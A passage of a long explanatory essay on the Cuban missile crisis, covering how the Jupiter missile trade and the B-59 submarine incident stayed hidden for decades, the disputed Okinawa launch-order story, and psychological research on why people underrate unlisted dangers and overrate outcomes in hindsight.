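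Maultsby's flight did not lead to nuclear use for several reasons, none of them a decision by Kennedy or Khrushchev. The Soviet fighters could not climb to the U-2's altitude. Maultsby, nearly out of fuel, realized his mistake, turned east, shut down his engine and glided most of the way home. American interceptors met him over Alaska without encountering any Soviet planes, and no Soviet commander treated the flight as the start of an attack. The flight is well documented, but there is much less evidence about how close it came to causing a nuclear explosion, since the two groups of fighters never met and the American pilots had no reason to fire.

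Kennedy had ordered neither the flight nor the nuclear missiles on the interceptors. He heard about the intrusion while it was happening or soon afterwards. Roger Hilsman, the State Department's intelligence chief, remembered him saying with a bitter laugh that there was always somebody who didn't get the word. Khrushchev complained about the flight in his letter of acceptance on 28 October, saying that at such an anxious time the Soviets could easily take an intruding American plane for a nuclear bomber. Nothing in the letter suggests that Khrushchev knew the American interceptors had been carrying nuclear missiles.

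## Why did the facts take decades to come out?

The secrecy began before the crisis was over. On 28 October, within hours of Khrushchev's announcement that he would withdraw his missiles, Kennedy telephoned the three living former presidents and misled each of them about how he had secured the withdrawal. He told Harry Truman that Washington had rejected a trade for the missiles in Turkey, as Peter Kornbluh recounts in The Nation's *The Cuban Missile Crisis Cover-Up* (2022). Khrushchev kept the secret too. Two days later he told the Czechoslovak leader, Antonín Novotný, that he had dropped his demand about Turkey and settled for an American promise not to invade Cuba, according to minutes in the National Security Archive's *The Cuban Missile Crisis @ 60* (2022).

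### The missiles in Turkey

Kennedy hid the promise partly to protect NATO, which had formally approved the missiles. Robert Kennedy told Dobrynin that announcing their removal would tear the alliance apart. The brothers were also thinking of their careers. When Khrushchev sent a private letter confirming the arrangement, Robert Kennedy handed it back on 30 October, explaining that such a letter might surface one day and do "irreparable harm to my political career". His memorandum about his 27 October talk with Dobrynin, also dated 30 October, mentioned the trade, but someone, possibly Robert Kennedy himself, crossed that out in pencil.

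The president also helped plant a false account in the press. His friend Charles Bartlett and the journalist Stewart Alsop wrote an inside story of the crisis for the Saturday Evening Post, which began to circulate in Washington in early December 1962. They quoted an unnamed official saying that Adlai Stevenson, the ambassador to the United Nations, had "wanted a Munich", a surrender like the one to Hitler in 1938. Stevenson had urged Kennedy to consider the kind of trade Kennedy later made. The historian Gregg Herken later found that Kennedy had penciled the Munich line into the draft himself.

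By Bundy's count, nine men knew of the promise to remove the Jupiter missiles, and they agreed to tell no one else. Dean Rusk, the secretary of state, cabled American ambassadors to deny any deal, and McNamara denied it to Congress. Air Force leaders dismantled the Jupiters in April 1963 without knowing about the agreement, according to the National Security Archive (2023). Some foreign leaders knew or suspected. Castro found out that spring, when Khrushchev was reading a document aloud to him and inadvertently included a passage that revealed the deal. Burr and Nuti, in *The Jupiter Missiles and the Endgame of the Cuban Missile Crisis*, cite Henry Kissinger's report that almost everyone in Italy's leadership believed in a Soviet-American agreement.

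Sorensen left the promise out of his 1965 biography of the president and later cut it from Robert Kennedy's posthumous 1969 memoir, *Thirteen Days*, which he edited. In the published text, Robert Kennedy tells Dobrynin that there can be no quid pro quo, but that the missiles will soon be gone anyway. Khrushchev contradicted this in the second volume of his memoirs, published in 1974, but he was a self-serving witness, and Bundy and Rusk went on denying an explicit deal.

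Bundy described the secret assurance in a 1988 book but still maintained that it had not been a bargain. According to the National Security Archive, the first authoritative American admission of a deal came in January 1989 at a conference in Moscow. Dobrynin complained there that *Thirteen Days* did not properly reflect his conversation with Robert Kennedy, and Sorensen confessed to editing the diary. Dobrynin's cable about the conversation became public in 1994, after the Japanese broadcaster NHK obtained a copy.

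### Putting the participants in one room

The Moscow meeting was one of a series that grew out of the work of James Blight, the psychologist who wrote about McNamara's fear. In 1986 Blight visited the National Security Archive, a private group that obtains secret government records, and found crates of newly released papers. Among them were McNamara's notes of a briefing on 21 October 1962, at which an Air Force general admitted to Kennedy that even a successful air strike would probably miss some of the missiles. Blight brought former officials together with scholars and declassified documents, a method he called critical oral history. Each witness's account could then be checked against the documents and challenged by people from the other side. Thomas Blanton traced the results in a 2012 essay for the Cold War International History Project.

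In March 1987 Kennedy's advisers met in the Florida Keys, where Bundy read out a letter from Rusk. Rusk wrote that on the evening of 27 October Kennedy had prepared a fallback in case the message through Dobrynin failed. Andrew Cordier, a former United Nations official, would ask the secretary-general to propose the missile trade in public, so that Kennedy could accept it. If this is true, Kennedy was more willing to settle than anyone had realized. But Rusk said that only he and the president had known of the plan, and two editors of the Kennedy tapes, Philip Zelikow and Ernest May, doubt the story.

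The tapes came out slowly. The Kennedy Library began to release transcripts in 1987 and declassified 17 hours of ExComm recordings in late 1996. Morgan dates the last batch to 2004. On the tape from 27 October, Kennedy says that if the record showed he could have traded the missiles away, "you don't have a very good war". An analysis of the recordings, published by the History News Network, found that his brother Robert, whom *Thirteen Days* had portrayed as a peacemaker, was confrontational from the first day to the last. It quotes a note he wrote on the night of 27 October, after seeing Dobrynin: "if we go in we go in hard".

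In January 1992, weeks after the Soviet Union collapsed, the participants met in Havana. General Gribkov mentioned the tactical nuclear weapons matter-of-factly during his presentation, and McNamara interrupted the interpreter to check that he had heard correctly. The Soviet military had treated the weapons as an ordinary military secret, and Moscow had no reason to bring them up during the settlement because Washington had never asked for their removal. Specialists in Soviet command and control doubted Gribkov at first, but papers in the Soviet military historian Dmitri Volkogonov's collection at the Library of Congress later showed that the deployment plans had included even more of these weapons than he had described. Nobody has found equally good evidence for his claim that commanders had oral permission to use them.

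On 26 October 1962 John McCone, the director of the CIA, showed Kennedy a photograph of a Luna launcher and raised the possibility of "tactical nuclear weapons for fighting troops in the field". Government reviewers cut that passage from the released tape, although the Kennedy Library's notes on the meeting quote it. Blanton found it still missing in 2012, twenty years after Gribkov had publicly disclosed the weapons.

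### What the submarine commanders left out

The captains of the four Soviet submarines hid the B-59 incident from their own government. In December 1962 they drafted a report for a debriefing in Moscow early the next year. Arkhipov probably wrote most of it, since he was to be the main speaker. Three of the four boats had been forced to surface in front of the US Navy, and the captains had to explain why. They wrote that the American anti-submarine forces were "a hundred times stronger than ours" and that an American torpedo had narrowly missed one of the boats, B-36. That attack probably never happened, since American ships had orders not to attack the submarines. The report did not mention that Savitsky had probably ordered his crew to ready a nuclear torpedo.

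The draft remained in private hands until July 2012, when Captain Ketov gave a copy to the historian Svetlana Savranskaya. By then the incident was public, because the journalist Alexander Mozgovoy had interviewed Orlov, the radio officer, and published his story in the newspaper Komsomolskaya Pravda in 1995. Arkhipov replied at a Moscow conference on 14 October 1997, with the three other captains present. He described the American harassment in detail, including more than 300 cannon shells, but the National Security Archive observes that he used the word "nuclear" only when he mentioned the newspaper's headline.

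Mozgovoy published a book on the submarines in the spring of 2002. That October, Orlov told his story at another conference in Havana, at the same table as John Peterson, who had served on one of the American destroyers. Ellsberg wrote that some of the dangers stayed unknown for forty years. In the case of B-59, that is about right for Americans, but Russian newspaper readers could have learned of it after thirty-three years.

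Not all of Orlov's fellow submariners accepted his account. Burr and Blanton (2002) reported in *U.S. and Soviet Naval Encounters During the Cuban Missile Crisis* that the other commanders did not believe Savitsky would have given the order Orlov described. But Ketov, one of the three other commanders, told Savranskaya in 2012 that Savitsky had given it. Ketov may never have shared the doubts, or he may have stopped protecting a dead colleague.

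### Lessons drawn from half the story

Officials and scholars drew lessons from the crisis long before these facts came out. About two weeks after Khrushchev backed down, the Pentagon's international security office completed a study of it. The analysts did not know about the trade or the near-collisions between American and Soviet forces. They called the crisis "a controlled conflict" and concluded that Moscow had yielded because the United States had convincingly threatened serious military action. Arthur Schlesinger, Kennedy's aide and biographer, praised the president's handling of it as "matchlessly calibrated".

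Political scientists built theories on this record. In *Essence of Decision* (1971), Graham Allison explained the crisis through models of how governments make decisions. Blanton thinks later evidence has made most of Allison's explanations obsolete. In the late 1980s, Garthoff warned in *Cuban Missile Crisis* that even a scrupulous scholar might draw distorted lessons from a one-sided account.

The missing facts all distorted the lesson in favor of threats. People who did not know about the trade credited the outcome entirely to threats, and those who did not know about the nuclear torpedoes and tactical warheads underestimated how dangerous the threats had been. On the evidence they had, it was reasonable to conclude that carefully measured pressure works and that a competent government can control the risk.

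Historians have only loosely tied this conclusion to American overconfidence in Vietnam. Blanton lists the "calibrated" escalation of that war among the policies for which the missile crisis served as a misleading analogy. Lyndon Johnson, Kennedy's vice president and successor, did not know about the trade and felt a strong rivalry with Kennedy even after his death. Bernstein asks whether Johnson might have negotiated more flexibly over Vietnam if he had known that Kennedy's finest hour had included a concession.

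He offers no evidence from Johnson's decisions about the war. Rusk, McNamara and Bundy all knew about the trade and stayed on to advise Johnson on Vietnam, so ignorance of the bargain cannot explain their confidence. Not knowing about the Soviet torpedoes and warheads might have contributed to it, but that is also a conjecture.

### The reported launch order on Okinawa

Late testimony can also describe dangers that never existed. John Bordne, a former Air Force missile mechanic, says that on 28 October 1962 his crew on Okinawa, a Japanese island then under American rule, received an order to launch nuclear cruise missiles. Ota (2015) reported the claim for the Japanese news agency Kyodo in *U.S. Veterans Reveal 1962 Nuclear Close Call Dodged in Okinawa*. Bordne told him that a coded message arrived from Kadena Air Base before dawn and matched the crew's own codes at every check. The crew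 then read out the targets of their four missiles and were puzzled to find that only one was in the Soviet Union. The alert level also seemed too low for a launch order, so their captain, William Bassett, stopped the countdown.

In a video shown at the United Nations that October, Bordne added that another crew was going ahead with its launch, so Bassett sent two men with pistols to stop them. He said he suggested asking the major at Kadena to confirm or withdraw the order, and the major, by then very nervous, withdrew it. Crews across the island had received orders to launch 32 missiles, according to the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *The Okinawa missiles of October* (2015).

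Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* (2015) reported that other veterans of the Okinawa sites found this implausible. Gene Stirewalt, whose team had checked the launch crews' work, said they would have been "neck-deep" in the inquiry after a near-launch. Dave Cooper, who maintained the missiles' engines, said Bordne could not have known the targets. The most damaging witness was the anonymous crewman whom Kyodo had presented as confirming the story. Stars and Stripes found him, and he said he had been in the power room and had known nothing of a launch order until Bordne told him, a year or less before the interview.

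George Mindling, a missile veteran who had left Bordne's story out of his history of these units, raised technical objections to it in *Near Nuclear Launch* (Mindling, 2025). He found no evidence that American forces in the Pacific had gone to DEFCON 2, the alert level Bordne remembered. A launch officer who served on Okinawa from 1965 told him that crews there had no launch keys and did not know their targets. Mindling also noted that the story did not include the armed men when he first heard it some years earlier.

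Ota answered that he had found no objective evidence that outweighed Bordne's testimony. The Air Force found no record of the incident, but Scott Sagan, a political scientist who studies nuclear accidents, pointed out that a gap in the official history would not disprove it, because organizations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. The submarine captains had done so in 1962. Bordne also wrote, in a letter that Perkins (2015) passed on to fellow veterans, that the Air Force had approved his memoir for publication. That approval is weak support for his story, because military reviewers look for secrets and have no reason to block an account of something that never happened.

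Bordne's account is probably false as he tells it, but it may be based on a smaller incident. Larry Havemann, who did the same job, thought somebody might have misinterpreted a message, and Mindling accepts that something unusual may have happened on that shift.

### Checking the stories

At first, the B-59 story was no better supported than Bordne's. Only one man, Orlov, told it, decades later, and officers who knew the captain did not believe him. The story became more credible as historians checked the parts they could. It was consistent with the American deck logs, a Soviet staff report of 25 September 1962 set out the plan to give each boat a nuclear torpedo, and two more members of the crew later supported Orlov's account of the order. When reporters checked Bordne's story in the same way, he was left without his only supporting witness.

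Documents can also show how much a memory has changed. Khrushchev recalled in his memoirs that Robert Kennedy had warned Dobrynin that the American military might overthrow the president. In Dobrynin's cable, written the night they met, Kennedy says only that some generals and others are "itching for a fight". But documents written at the time can mislead too. Zelikow and May prefer Robert Kennedy's memorandum to Dobrynin's cable. Blanton prefers the cable, because Dobrynin wrote it right away, while Kennedy wrote his memorandum when the crisis was over and officials were claiming credit.

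Some records no longer exist. In 1974, after the Supreme Court ruled that President Nixon could not withhold his White House tapes, the Joint Chiefs of Staff ordered the recordings of their meetings destroyed. Only 31 pages of notes survive from the missile crisis.

Other records remain closed. In 2012 Blanton described the archives of the KGB, Soviet military intelligence and the General Staff as almost completely off limits. As of October 2022, Russia had not declassified its files on Operation Kama, the submarine voyage. The Cold War International History Project noted that even the Russian Foreign Ministry papers released in the 1990s came without telegram numbers or file locations, which makes it hard for other scholars to find the originals.

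The US government has kept some information classified even after it became public. In the National Security Archive's *Dubious Secrets of the Cuban Missile Crisis* (2014), William Burr showed that the Pentagon was still deleting Khrushchev's public statements about the missiles in Turkey from fifty-year-old records. In the summer of 2015, Burr asked the Air Force for the full history of the Okinawa missile units and was prepared to wait up to eight years for an answer.

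## Why are such routes so hard to list in advance?

Secrecy explains why historians learned of these dangers so late, but only partly why the leaders missed them. Kennedy suspected that his officers might fire without permission, and his planners had traced a war from Cuba to Turkey and on to a general nuclear exchange. Yet neither the American nor the Soviet government is known to have drawn up anything like a full list of escalation paths. Anyone who tried would have faced four obstacles. Each government held facts the other lacked. Military precautions can affect one another in ways nobody planned. People tend to treat what they cannot picture as unlikely. And in a nuclear crisis, each side may deliberately let the danger grow to frighten the other.

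### Facts that only one side holds

Some paths to nuclear war are visible only to someone who knows both sides' secrets. In October 1962 the US Navy knew its practice charges were harmless, and the Soviet submarine captains knew they carried nuclear torpedoes. Anyone who knew both facts would have seen the danger, but nobody knew both.

Governments take the most care to hide the facts that the other side would need to foresee these routes. Moscow kept its tactical warheads in Cuba secret, so they could not deter an American landing, and the Pentagon went on planning one.

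Each side can try to guess what the other is hiding, but the guesses depend on one another. Roberta Wohlstetter, a historian of military intelligence, compared the missile crisis with Japan's 1941 attack on Pearl Harbor in an essay excerpted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). She argued that each side interprets evidence about its opponent according to the risks it thinks the opponent will take. Those depend on the risks the opponent sees, which in turn depend on how the opponent interprets the first side. In her view, Washington underestimated the risks that Japan would take in 1941 and Khrushchev in 1962, while Japan and Khrushchev underestimated how forcefully the United States would respond.

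Even a single government may fail to put together the facts it already has. American intelligence could read top-secret Japanese codes in 1941, and Washington could usually predict Japan's diplomatic moves and troop deployments. But *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) showed that the relevant facts were scattered among several agencies, and that security rules kept some of them from people who needed them. Many other signals pointed to a Japanese move into Southeast Asia or Siberia. More information would have helped only if somebody had been looking for an attack on Hawaii.

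### Precautions that interact

A government can also fail to foresee what its own forces will do. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some technologies are bound to produce serious accidents because they have two features. Their parts affect one another in ways that the designers did not intend and the operators cannot see (interactive complexity), and one event follows another too quickly for anyone to step in (tight coupling). Several small faults, each harmless alone, can then combine into a disaster. Engineers can list the ways each part might fail, but the combinations soon become too numerous to list. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three.

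The British foreign policy institute Chatham House describes nuclear forces in the same terms, using an image from the psychologist James Reason. Each layer of safeguards is like a slice of Swiss cheese, and an accident happens when the holes in all the slices line up.

In *The Limits of Safety* (1993), Scott Sagan tested Perrow's theory on the American nuclear forces, comparing it with more optimistic research on organizations that run dangerous technology with very few accidents. He found many more dangerous incidents than the optimistic research had led him to expect. On 25 October 1962, for example, a guard at an air defense center in Duluth, Minnesota, mistook a bear climbing the fence for an intruder, shot at it and set off the sabotage alarm, which also rang at other bases. At Volk Field in Wisconsin, somebody had wired the alarm wrongly, so it sounded the signal for nuclear-armed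 interceptors to take off. The pilots believed that war had begun, because they knew there would be no practice drills at that level of alert. An officer stopped them by driving toward the runway with his headlights flashing.

Each precaution in this story made sense. The linked alarms warned other bases of sabotage, the Air Force had spread out its interceptors so that a surprise attack would not destroy them on the ground, and the ban on drills prevented confusion. An inspector who checked these measures one at a time would have approved all of them. But combined with a wiring mistake, they nearly caused interceptors to take off with nuclear weapons in response to a bear.

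Todd La Porte, one of the researchers behind the optimistic view, complained that Sagan had turned it into a straw man. La Porte and his colleagues had studied how some organizations avoid disaster, and had never promised that others could do so by copying them. The incidents can also be interpreted more reassuringly, since none of them led to a nuclear explosion or a war. The officer with the headlights may have been a stroke of luck, or he may have been the last layer of defense working as intended. Even if the interceptors had taken off, the pilots would have found no Soviet bombers to shoot at.

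Two years before the crisis, Schelling (1960) made a more general objection in *Meteors, Mischief, and War*, writing that it is easy to imagine an accident but much harder to trace how one might lead to war. "Accidents do not cause war," he wrote. "Decisions cause war." On his account, accidents are dangerous because of the advantage of striking first. A government that loses nothing by waiting an hour can look for better evidence before it acts, but one that fears its weapons will not survive the hour may attack on a false alarm.

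This argument weakens Nitze's case for calm. American nuclear superiority probably made the Soviets cautious while they had time to think. But the side with a few vulnerable missiles has the most to lose by waiting when it believes an attack is on the way. Schelling's article was about decisions by governments, however, while on submarine B-59 a captain would have decided whether to use the first nuclear weapon.

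### Judging likelihood by what comes to mind

In his 1962 foreword to Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, Schelling observed that American planners in 1941 had been so busy with the moves they thought obvious that they neglected the one Japan made. He blamed a tendency to "confuse the unfamiliar with the improbable". A possibility that nobody has studied looks strange, and people assume that what looks strange is improbable and so not worth studying. They therefore dismiss it without looking at evidence about how likely it is.

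Schelling put the point more sharply in a 1987 essay on war games, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Thomas Schelling a person cannot draw up a list of things* (2020). He wrote that no one, however rigorous or imaginative, can "draw up a list of things that would never occur to him". His own experience suggests that knowing about this limit does not help much. Not long after he wrote the foreword, he had no believable path to nuclear war to offer Stanley Kubrick.

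People judge an event to be likely if they can easily recall or imagine examples of it, a habit psychologists call the availability heuristic. This often works, because common events are easier to remember than rare ones. It fails for events that have never happened, and in 1962 nobody had ever seen a war between two nuclear powers. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) cites a study of people living on flood plains, who tended to treat the worst flood they had recently seen as the worst that could come.

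The same three psychologists had tested how well people notice what a list leaves out. Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein's *Fault Trees* (1978) used a diagram of reasons a car might fail to start, with six named branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh for "all other problems". College students imagined 100 trips delayed by a car that would not start and divided them among the branches. Ninety-three students saw the full diagram, 29 saw one without the starting, ignition and mischief branches, and 26 saw one without the battery, fuel and engine branches.

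Students who noticed the gap should have moved the missing causes into "all other problems". On the full diagram, the starting system, ignition and mischief accounted for 39 percent of the delays and "all other" for 7.8 percent. The first shortened diagram left out those three causes, so the students who saw it should have put "all other" at 46.8 percent. They put it at 14 percent and assigned most of the missing failures to the battery and the fuel system. The researchers then repeated the test on professional mechanics who averaged about 15 years of experience.

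| Group | "All other" on the full diagram | What it should have been after the cuts | What people gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, first shortened diagram | 7.8% | 46.8% | 14.0% |
| Students, second shortened diagram | 7.8% | 61.1% | 22.7% |
| Mechanics, first shortened diagram | 6.0% | 44.1% | 21.5% |

Slovic and his colleagues describe the mechanics as almost as insensitive as the students, which is a little harsh. On the same diagram, the students moved about 16 percent of the missing causes into "all other" and the mechanics about 41 percent. Expertise seems to have helped, though there were only 29 mechanics. But the mechanics still overlooked more than half of what was missing, in a subject they had worked on for years. In a second experiment, people who saw a shortened diagram also thought the car was less likely to fail to start. This result is the most relevant to nuclear risk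 because it means an incomplete list of dangers can lower a person's estimate of the total danger.

Later researchers confirmed the effect but disagreed about its cause. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three explanations. They found support for availability (people do not think of the missing causes) and some for ambiguity (people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to). They found no support for the idea that people trust the diagram because it looks authoritative.

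Fox and Clemen (2005) proposed in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis* that people start by assigning equal probability to every listed category and then adjust too little. If so, a planner who lists ten paths to war and adds an eleventh category for everything else would start by giving that category about one eleventh of the risk, however many paths it covers. They found that the bias shrinks as people learn more about a subject, though even leading experts in decision analysis showed it.

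Doctors make the same mistake. Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues (1995), in *Probability Judgment in Medicine*, described a young woman with abdominal pain to 59 hospital doctors at Stanford. Half of them judged the probabilities of two named diagnoses and "none of the above", and gave "none of the above" 50 percent on average. The others saw three more diagnoses by name, and gave those three and "none of the above" a total of 69 percent. Tversky and Koehler (1994), in *Support Theory*, built a general theory on the finding that splitting a general possibility into specific cases, called unpacking, raises the probability people assign to it. But Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski compared descriptions of the same events with and without specific cases and did not find the increase that the theory predicts. The evidence that people neglect missing items is stronger than the evidence that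 listing items always makes an event seem likelier.

Leaders can't rely on experience to correct such errors, because they face few nuclear crises and may never find out that they overlooked a path to war in one that ended peacefully. Weather forecasters, by contrast, predict rain well because they make many forecasts and soon learn whether they were right, as McDermott (2026) points out in *The Influence of Psychological Factors in the Search for Strategic Stability*.

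### Threats that leave something to chance

In a nuclear crisis, governments also create uncertainty on purpose. Schelling explained in the early 1960s that a government cannot credibly threaten to start a war that would destroy it, but it can take a step that makes such a war more likely to start by itself. He compared two hostile nuclear powers to two climbers chained together at the edge of a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, but either can move closer to the edge or dance on loose gravel, and the one who can bear less danger will give in. Schelling called this the "threat that leaves something to chance", and the general practice is known as brinkmanship.

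The risk of nuclear war may come from a path that everyone can see, such as a warship meeting a freighter at the quarantine line. But military pressure also puts more ships, planes and alerted crews close to the enemy, which opens paths that nobody has thought of. A leader who closed all these paths would also lose the leverage that the risk gives him.

In *The Psychology of Nuclear Brinkmanship* (2023), Pauly and McDermott use the Cuban missile crisis as an example. They write that, on the usual theory, Kennedy's quarantine pressured Khrushchev by raising the possibility that someone would shoot. A stray U-2, the shootdown of another over Cuba and several false missile warnings then made the crisis seem to be slipping out of control, and Khrushchev gave in first. Robert Kennedy's warning to Dobrynin about the demands of the American military fits this account, but the president's conduct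 fits less well, because he spent much of the crisis trying to prevent the kind of incident that supposedly gave him leverage.

The political scientist Robert Powell found a gap in Schelling's theory. If both sides can still retaliate after any attack, starting a nuclear war remains irrational however tense the crisis becomes. Unless leaders lose control of their weapons, war can begin only if someone acts irrationally. Powell thought such an act so implausible that nothing would be left to chance.

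Pauly and McDermott argue that leaders can keep control of their weapons and still behave unpredictably. Leaders may overreact to an accident or fail to control their own anger or fear, for example after a humiliation. Or they may fail to control others, such as their officers, whose actions the enemy then mistakes for deliberate policy. Pauly and McDermott also doubt that crises escalate in even steps. They expect tipping points, where little changes until some event causes a sudden jump.

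Their argument is theoretical and gives no estimate of how often leaders lose their tempers at such moments. If it is right, though, some paths to nuclear war depend on how one person will feel on some future day, and no planner can list those. They also focus on the leader with authority over the weapons and leave out bureaucracy, so their theory fits Kennedy and Khrushchev better than it fits a submarine captain or General Pliyev.

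### Seven classes of scenario

Analysts cannot list every path, but they can list the kinds. *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023), the first report from a National Academies study requested by the US Congress, identifies seven classes of scenario that might lead to nuclear war. The descriptions below give the usual meanings of the terms.

| Class | How the war would begin |
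|---|---|
| Preventive | One side attacks now because it expects its enemy to be stronger later |
| Preemptive | One side attacks because it believes that an enemy attack is about to come |
| Escalatory | A smaller conflict grows until someone uses a nuclear weapon |
| Catalytic | A third party draws two nuclear powers into a war with each other |
| Accidental | A technical fault or a human mistake sets off or launches a weapon |
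| Unauthorized | Someone with access to a weapon uses it without permission |
| Misinformed | Someone acts on false information, such as a mistaken warning of attack |

The committee warned that the classes overlap, as when an accident produces a false warning, and that estimates have to account for these connections. It presented the seven classes as examples, without claiming that the list was complete. It said analysts will underestimate the risk unless they include every class they can think of.

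The warning is sound, but the words "can envision" raise Schelling's problem again. *How Many Alternatives?* describes the problem in general terms. Standard methods of calculating probability assume a single complete list of possible outcomes, and in many practical situations nobody has one.

The missile crisis suggests that analysts can name every class of route to nuclear war and still put the probability of one far too low, and that this was a greater danger than leaving out a whole class. The B-59 case was escalatory, misinformed and at least partly unauthorized, and the stray U-2 could have led to war through an accident and a misreading of it. Kennedy's advisers would have recognized all of these classes. Kennedy worried about unauthorized use, but he didn't know about the Soviet nuclear torpedoes, so he could not tell how much weight to give that risk.

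### The arithmetic of many small dangers

A simple calculation shows how much an incomplete list can matter. Suppose a crisis contains twenty paths to nuclear use, each with a 0.5 percent chance of leading there, and that what happens on one path does not affect the others. Each path has a 0.995 chance of not leading to nuclear use, so the chance that none of them does is 0.995 to the twentieth power, or about 0.905. The total risk is therefore about 9.5 percent.

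A planner who sees ten of the paths makes the same calculation and finds a risk of 4.9 percent. His arithmetic is right, and so are his ten estimates. Someone who sees four paths finds 2 percent, which is McNamara's figure for the crisis, and someone who sees two finds 1 percent, which is Bundy's. The example shows how careful people could arrive at such figures when the real risk was several times higher, but its numbers are invented, so it does not show that McNamara and Bundy were wrong.

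No single path looks worth worrying about. An official who ignores any danger smaller than one in a hundred will ignore all twenty paths. If he closes one, perhaps by weakening the military plan, he lowers the total risk only from 9.5 to 9.1 percent. A general could correctly object that this precaution hardly matters, and the same objection would apply to closing any of the other nineteen.

The total risk is lower when paths share a cause. Suppose that all twenty depend on an American attack on Cuba, that the chance of an attack is 10 percent, and that after an attack each path has a 5 percent chance of leading to nuclear use. Each path still has a 0.5 percent chance overall, but the total is about 6.4 percent instead of 9.5. A planner who sees only ten of the paths finds 4 percent, so he misses less of the risk than he would if the paths were independent. In the extreme case, the twenty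 paths are one path described in twenty ways, and the total risk is 0.5 percent. Some of the dangers of 1962 overlapped, such as the shootdown and the tactical weapons, so anyone who adds them up as if they were independent will exaggerate the total risk.

A shared cause also makes one decision much more dangerous than the average suggests. In the same example, the risk of nuclear use is 6.4 percent for the crisis as a whole but 64 percent after an attack. A president deciding whether to attack needs the second figure, and the first could badly mislead him. The planner with ten paths would tell him that the risk after an attack is 40 percent.

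### Long chains and vivid stories

Critics of such reasoning can fairly ask where the 0.5 percent comes from. A path to nuclear war is usually long, and every step has to happen. Suppose that American aircraft bomb Cuba, troops land, Pliyev loses contact with Moscow, his officers break the ban and release a warhead, and a crew fires it. If each of these five steps has a 30 percent chance once the earlier ones have happened, the chance that all five happen is about one in 400. Because each step is believable, it is easy to think the whole story is as likely as its individual steps.

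People sometimes judge a detailed scenario to be more likely than one of the events in it. In 1982, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked one group of professional forecasters how likely the United States and the Soviet Union were to break off diplomatic relations. They asked another group how likely it was that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that a break would follow. The second group gave the higher probability because the added detail made the story easier to believe. But a break can happen without an invasion, so it must be at least as likely as the two together.

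Naming an outcome can have a similar effect. Redelmeier and his colleagues described a heart attack patient to 52 expert physicians in Tel Aviv and asked each to estimate the probability of one of four outcomes, from death in the hospital to survival for more than ten years. The four outcomes covered every possibility, so their probabilities should have added up to 100 percent, but the average estimates added up to 164 percent. Slovic and his colleagues similarly note that merely discussing an unlikely hazard in public can make it seem more dangerous, regardless of the evidence.

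In 1960 Schelling praised the novel *Red Alert*, in which an American general starts a war on his own initiative, as more thoughtful than any nonfiction on how a war might begin. He was impressed by how plausible a story the author could invent, but he warned that the crucial details might have been made up to suit the plot.

A leader without a list of the paths to war tends to underrate those he has not thought of, while a reader who has just heard the story of B-59 in detail may overrate that path. The total risk also depends on the number of possible chains of events, not just their length. Twenty independent chains as unlikely as the one above would give a risk of nearly 5 percent, and nobody knows how many there were.

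Multiplying the probabilities of the steps can also make a chain look safer than it is. Three safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together only one time in a thousand if their failures are independent. But if half of each safeguard's failures come from a single cause that defeats all three, they will fail together about one time in twenty. Engineers call this a common-mode failure. Slovic and his colleagues cite the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because the designers had not kept their control cables apart. On B-59, heat, bad air and the lack of news from Moscow affected every officer who might have stopped the captain. Arkhipov apparently stayed calm in the same conditions, so the safeguards did not all fail, but they were weaker than the number of officers would suggest.

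## How does knowing the outcome change people's judgment of the past?

Baruch Fischhoff, one of the three psychologists who tested people with the diagram of car faults, had earlier measured how knowing an outcome affects judgment, in his doctoral research in Jerusalem in the early 1970s. He writes in *Judgment and Decision Making* that he was strongly influenced by Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor, which showed how critics blamed American leaders for missing signals that became clear only after the attack.

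### The war with the Gurkhas

Fischhoff published his experiments in 1975, and a medical journal later reprinted them as *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003). He gave Israeli students a passage of about 150 words on the war that began in 1814 between the British in India and the Gurkhas of Nepal. He chose this war because few of the students would know how it ended. The Gurkhas had only about 12,000 men, but they were brave and fought on ground that suited their raids. The British commanders were used to fighting on the plains and learned caution only after several defeats.

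One group read the passage alone. Four other groups read it with an extra sentence at the end, which gave each group a different outcome. The British in fact won, so three of these groups read something false. Fischhoff then asked everyone how likely each outcome had been, in the light of the passage, with the four probabilities adding up to 100 percent. These are the average answers from 100 English-speaking students, about 20 in each group:

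| Outcome | Students who read no ending | Students who read that this outcome happened |
|---|---|---|
| British victory | 33.8% | 57.2% |
| Gurkha victory | 21.3% | 38.4% |
| Stalemate without a peace settlement | 32.3% | 48.0% |
| Stalemate with a peace settlement | 12.3% | 27.0% |

Fischhoff did the same with three other stories, one about a near-riot in Atlanta and two about psychotherapy patients, and repeated two of the four stories with a second class. In all 24 comparisons, students who read that an outcome had happened gave it a higher probability than students who had read no ending, by 10.8 percentage points on average. He called this "creeping determinism", a drift toward thinking that whatever happened had to happen. But only about 2 percent of the students who read an ending called it certain, and nearly 30 percent gave it no higher a probability than the average student who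 had read none.

The ending also changed which facts seemed important to students. They rated the importance of each statement in the passage on a seven-point scale. The statement that British officers learned caution after sharp reverses scored 5.78 among those who read that the British won and 4.11 among those who read that the Gurkhas won.

These shifts are not necessarily mistakes, because an outcome is evidence of how likely it was. *I Knew It Would Happen* (Fischhoff and Beyth, 1974) gives the example of an urn with an unknown mix of red and blue balls. Someone draws two red and two blue, putting each ball back, and reasonably gives blue a 50 percent chance on the next draw. If the next ball is blue, he should slightly raise his estimate of how likely blue was (to 57 percent, if he began by treating every mix as equally plausible). But nobody can calculate how far a single war should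 move an estimate. Fischhoff's example was thermonuclear war in the 1960s. If someone says its chance was zero, 7 percent or 98.6 percent, nobody can prove him wrong, because the record rules out only 100 percent.

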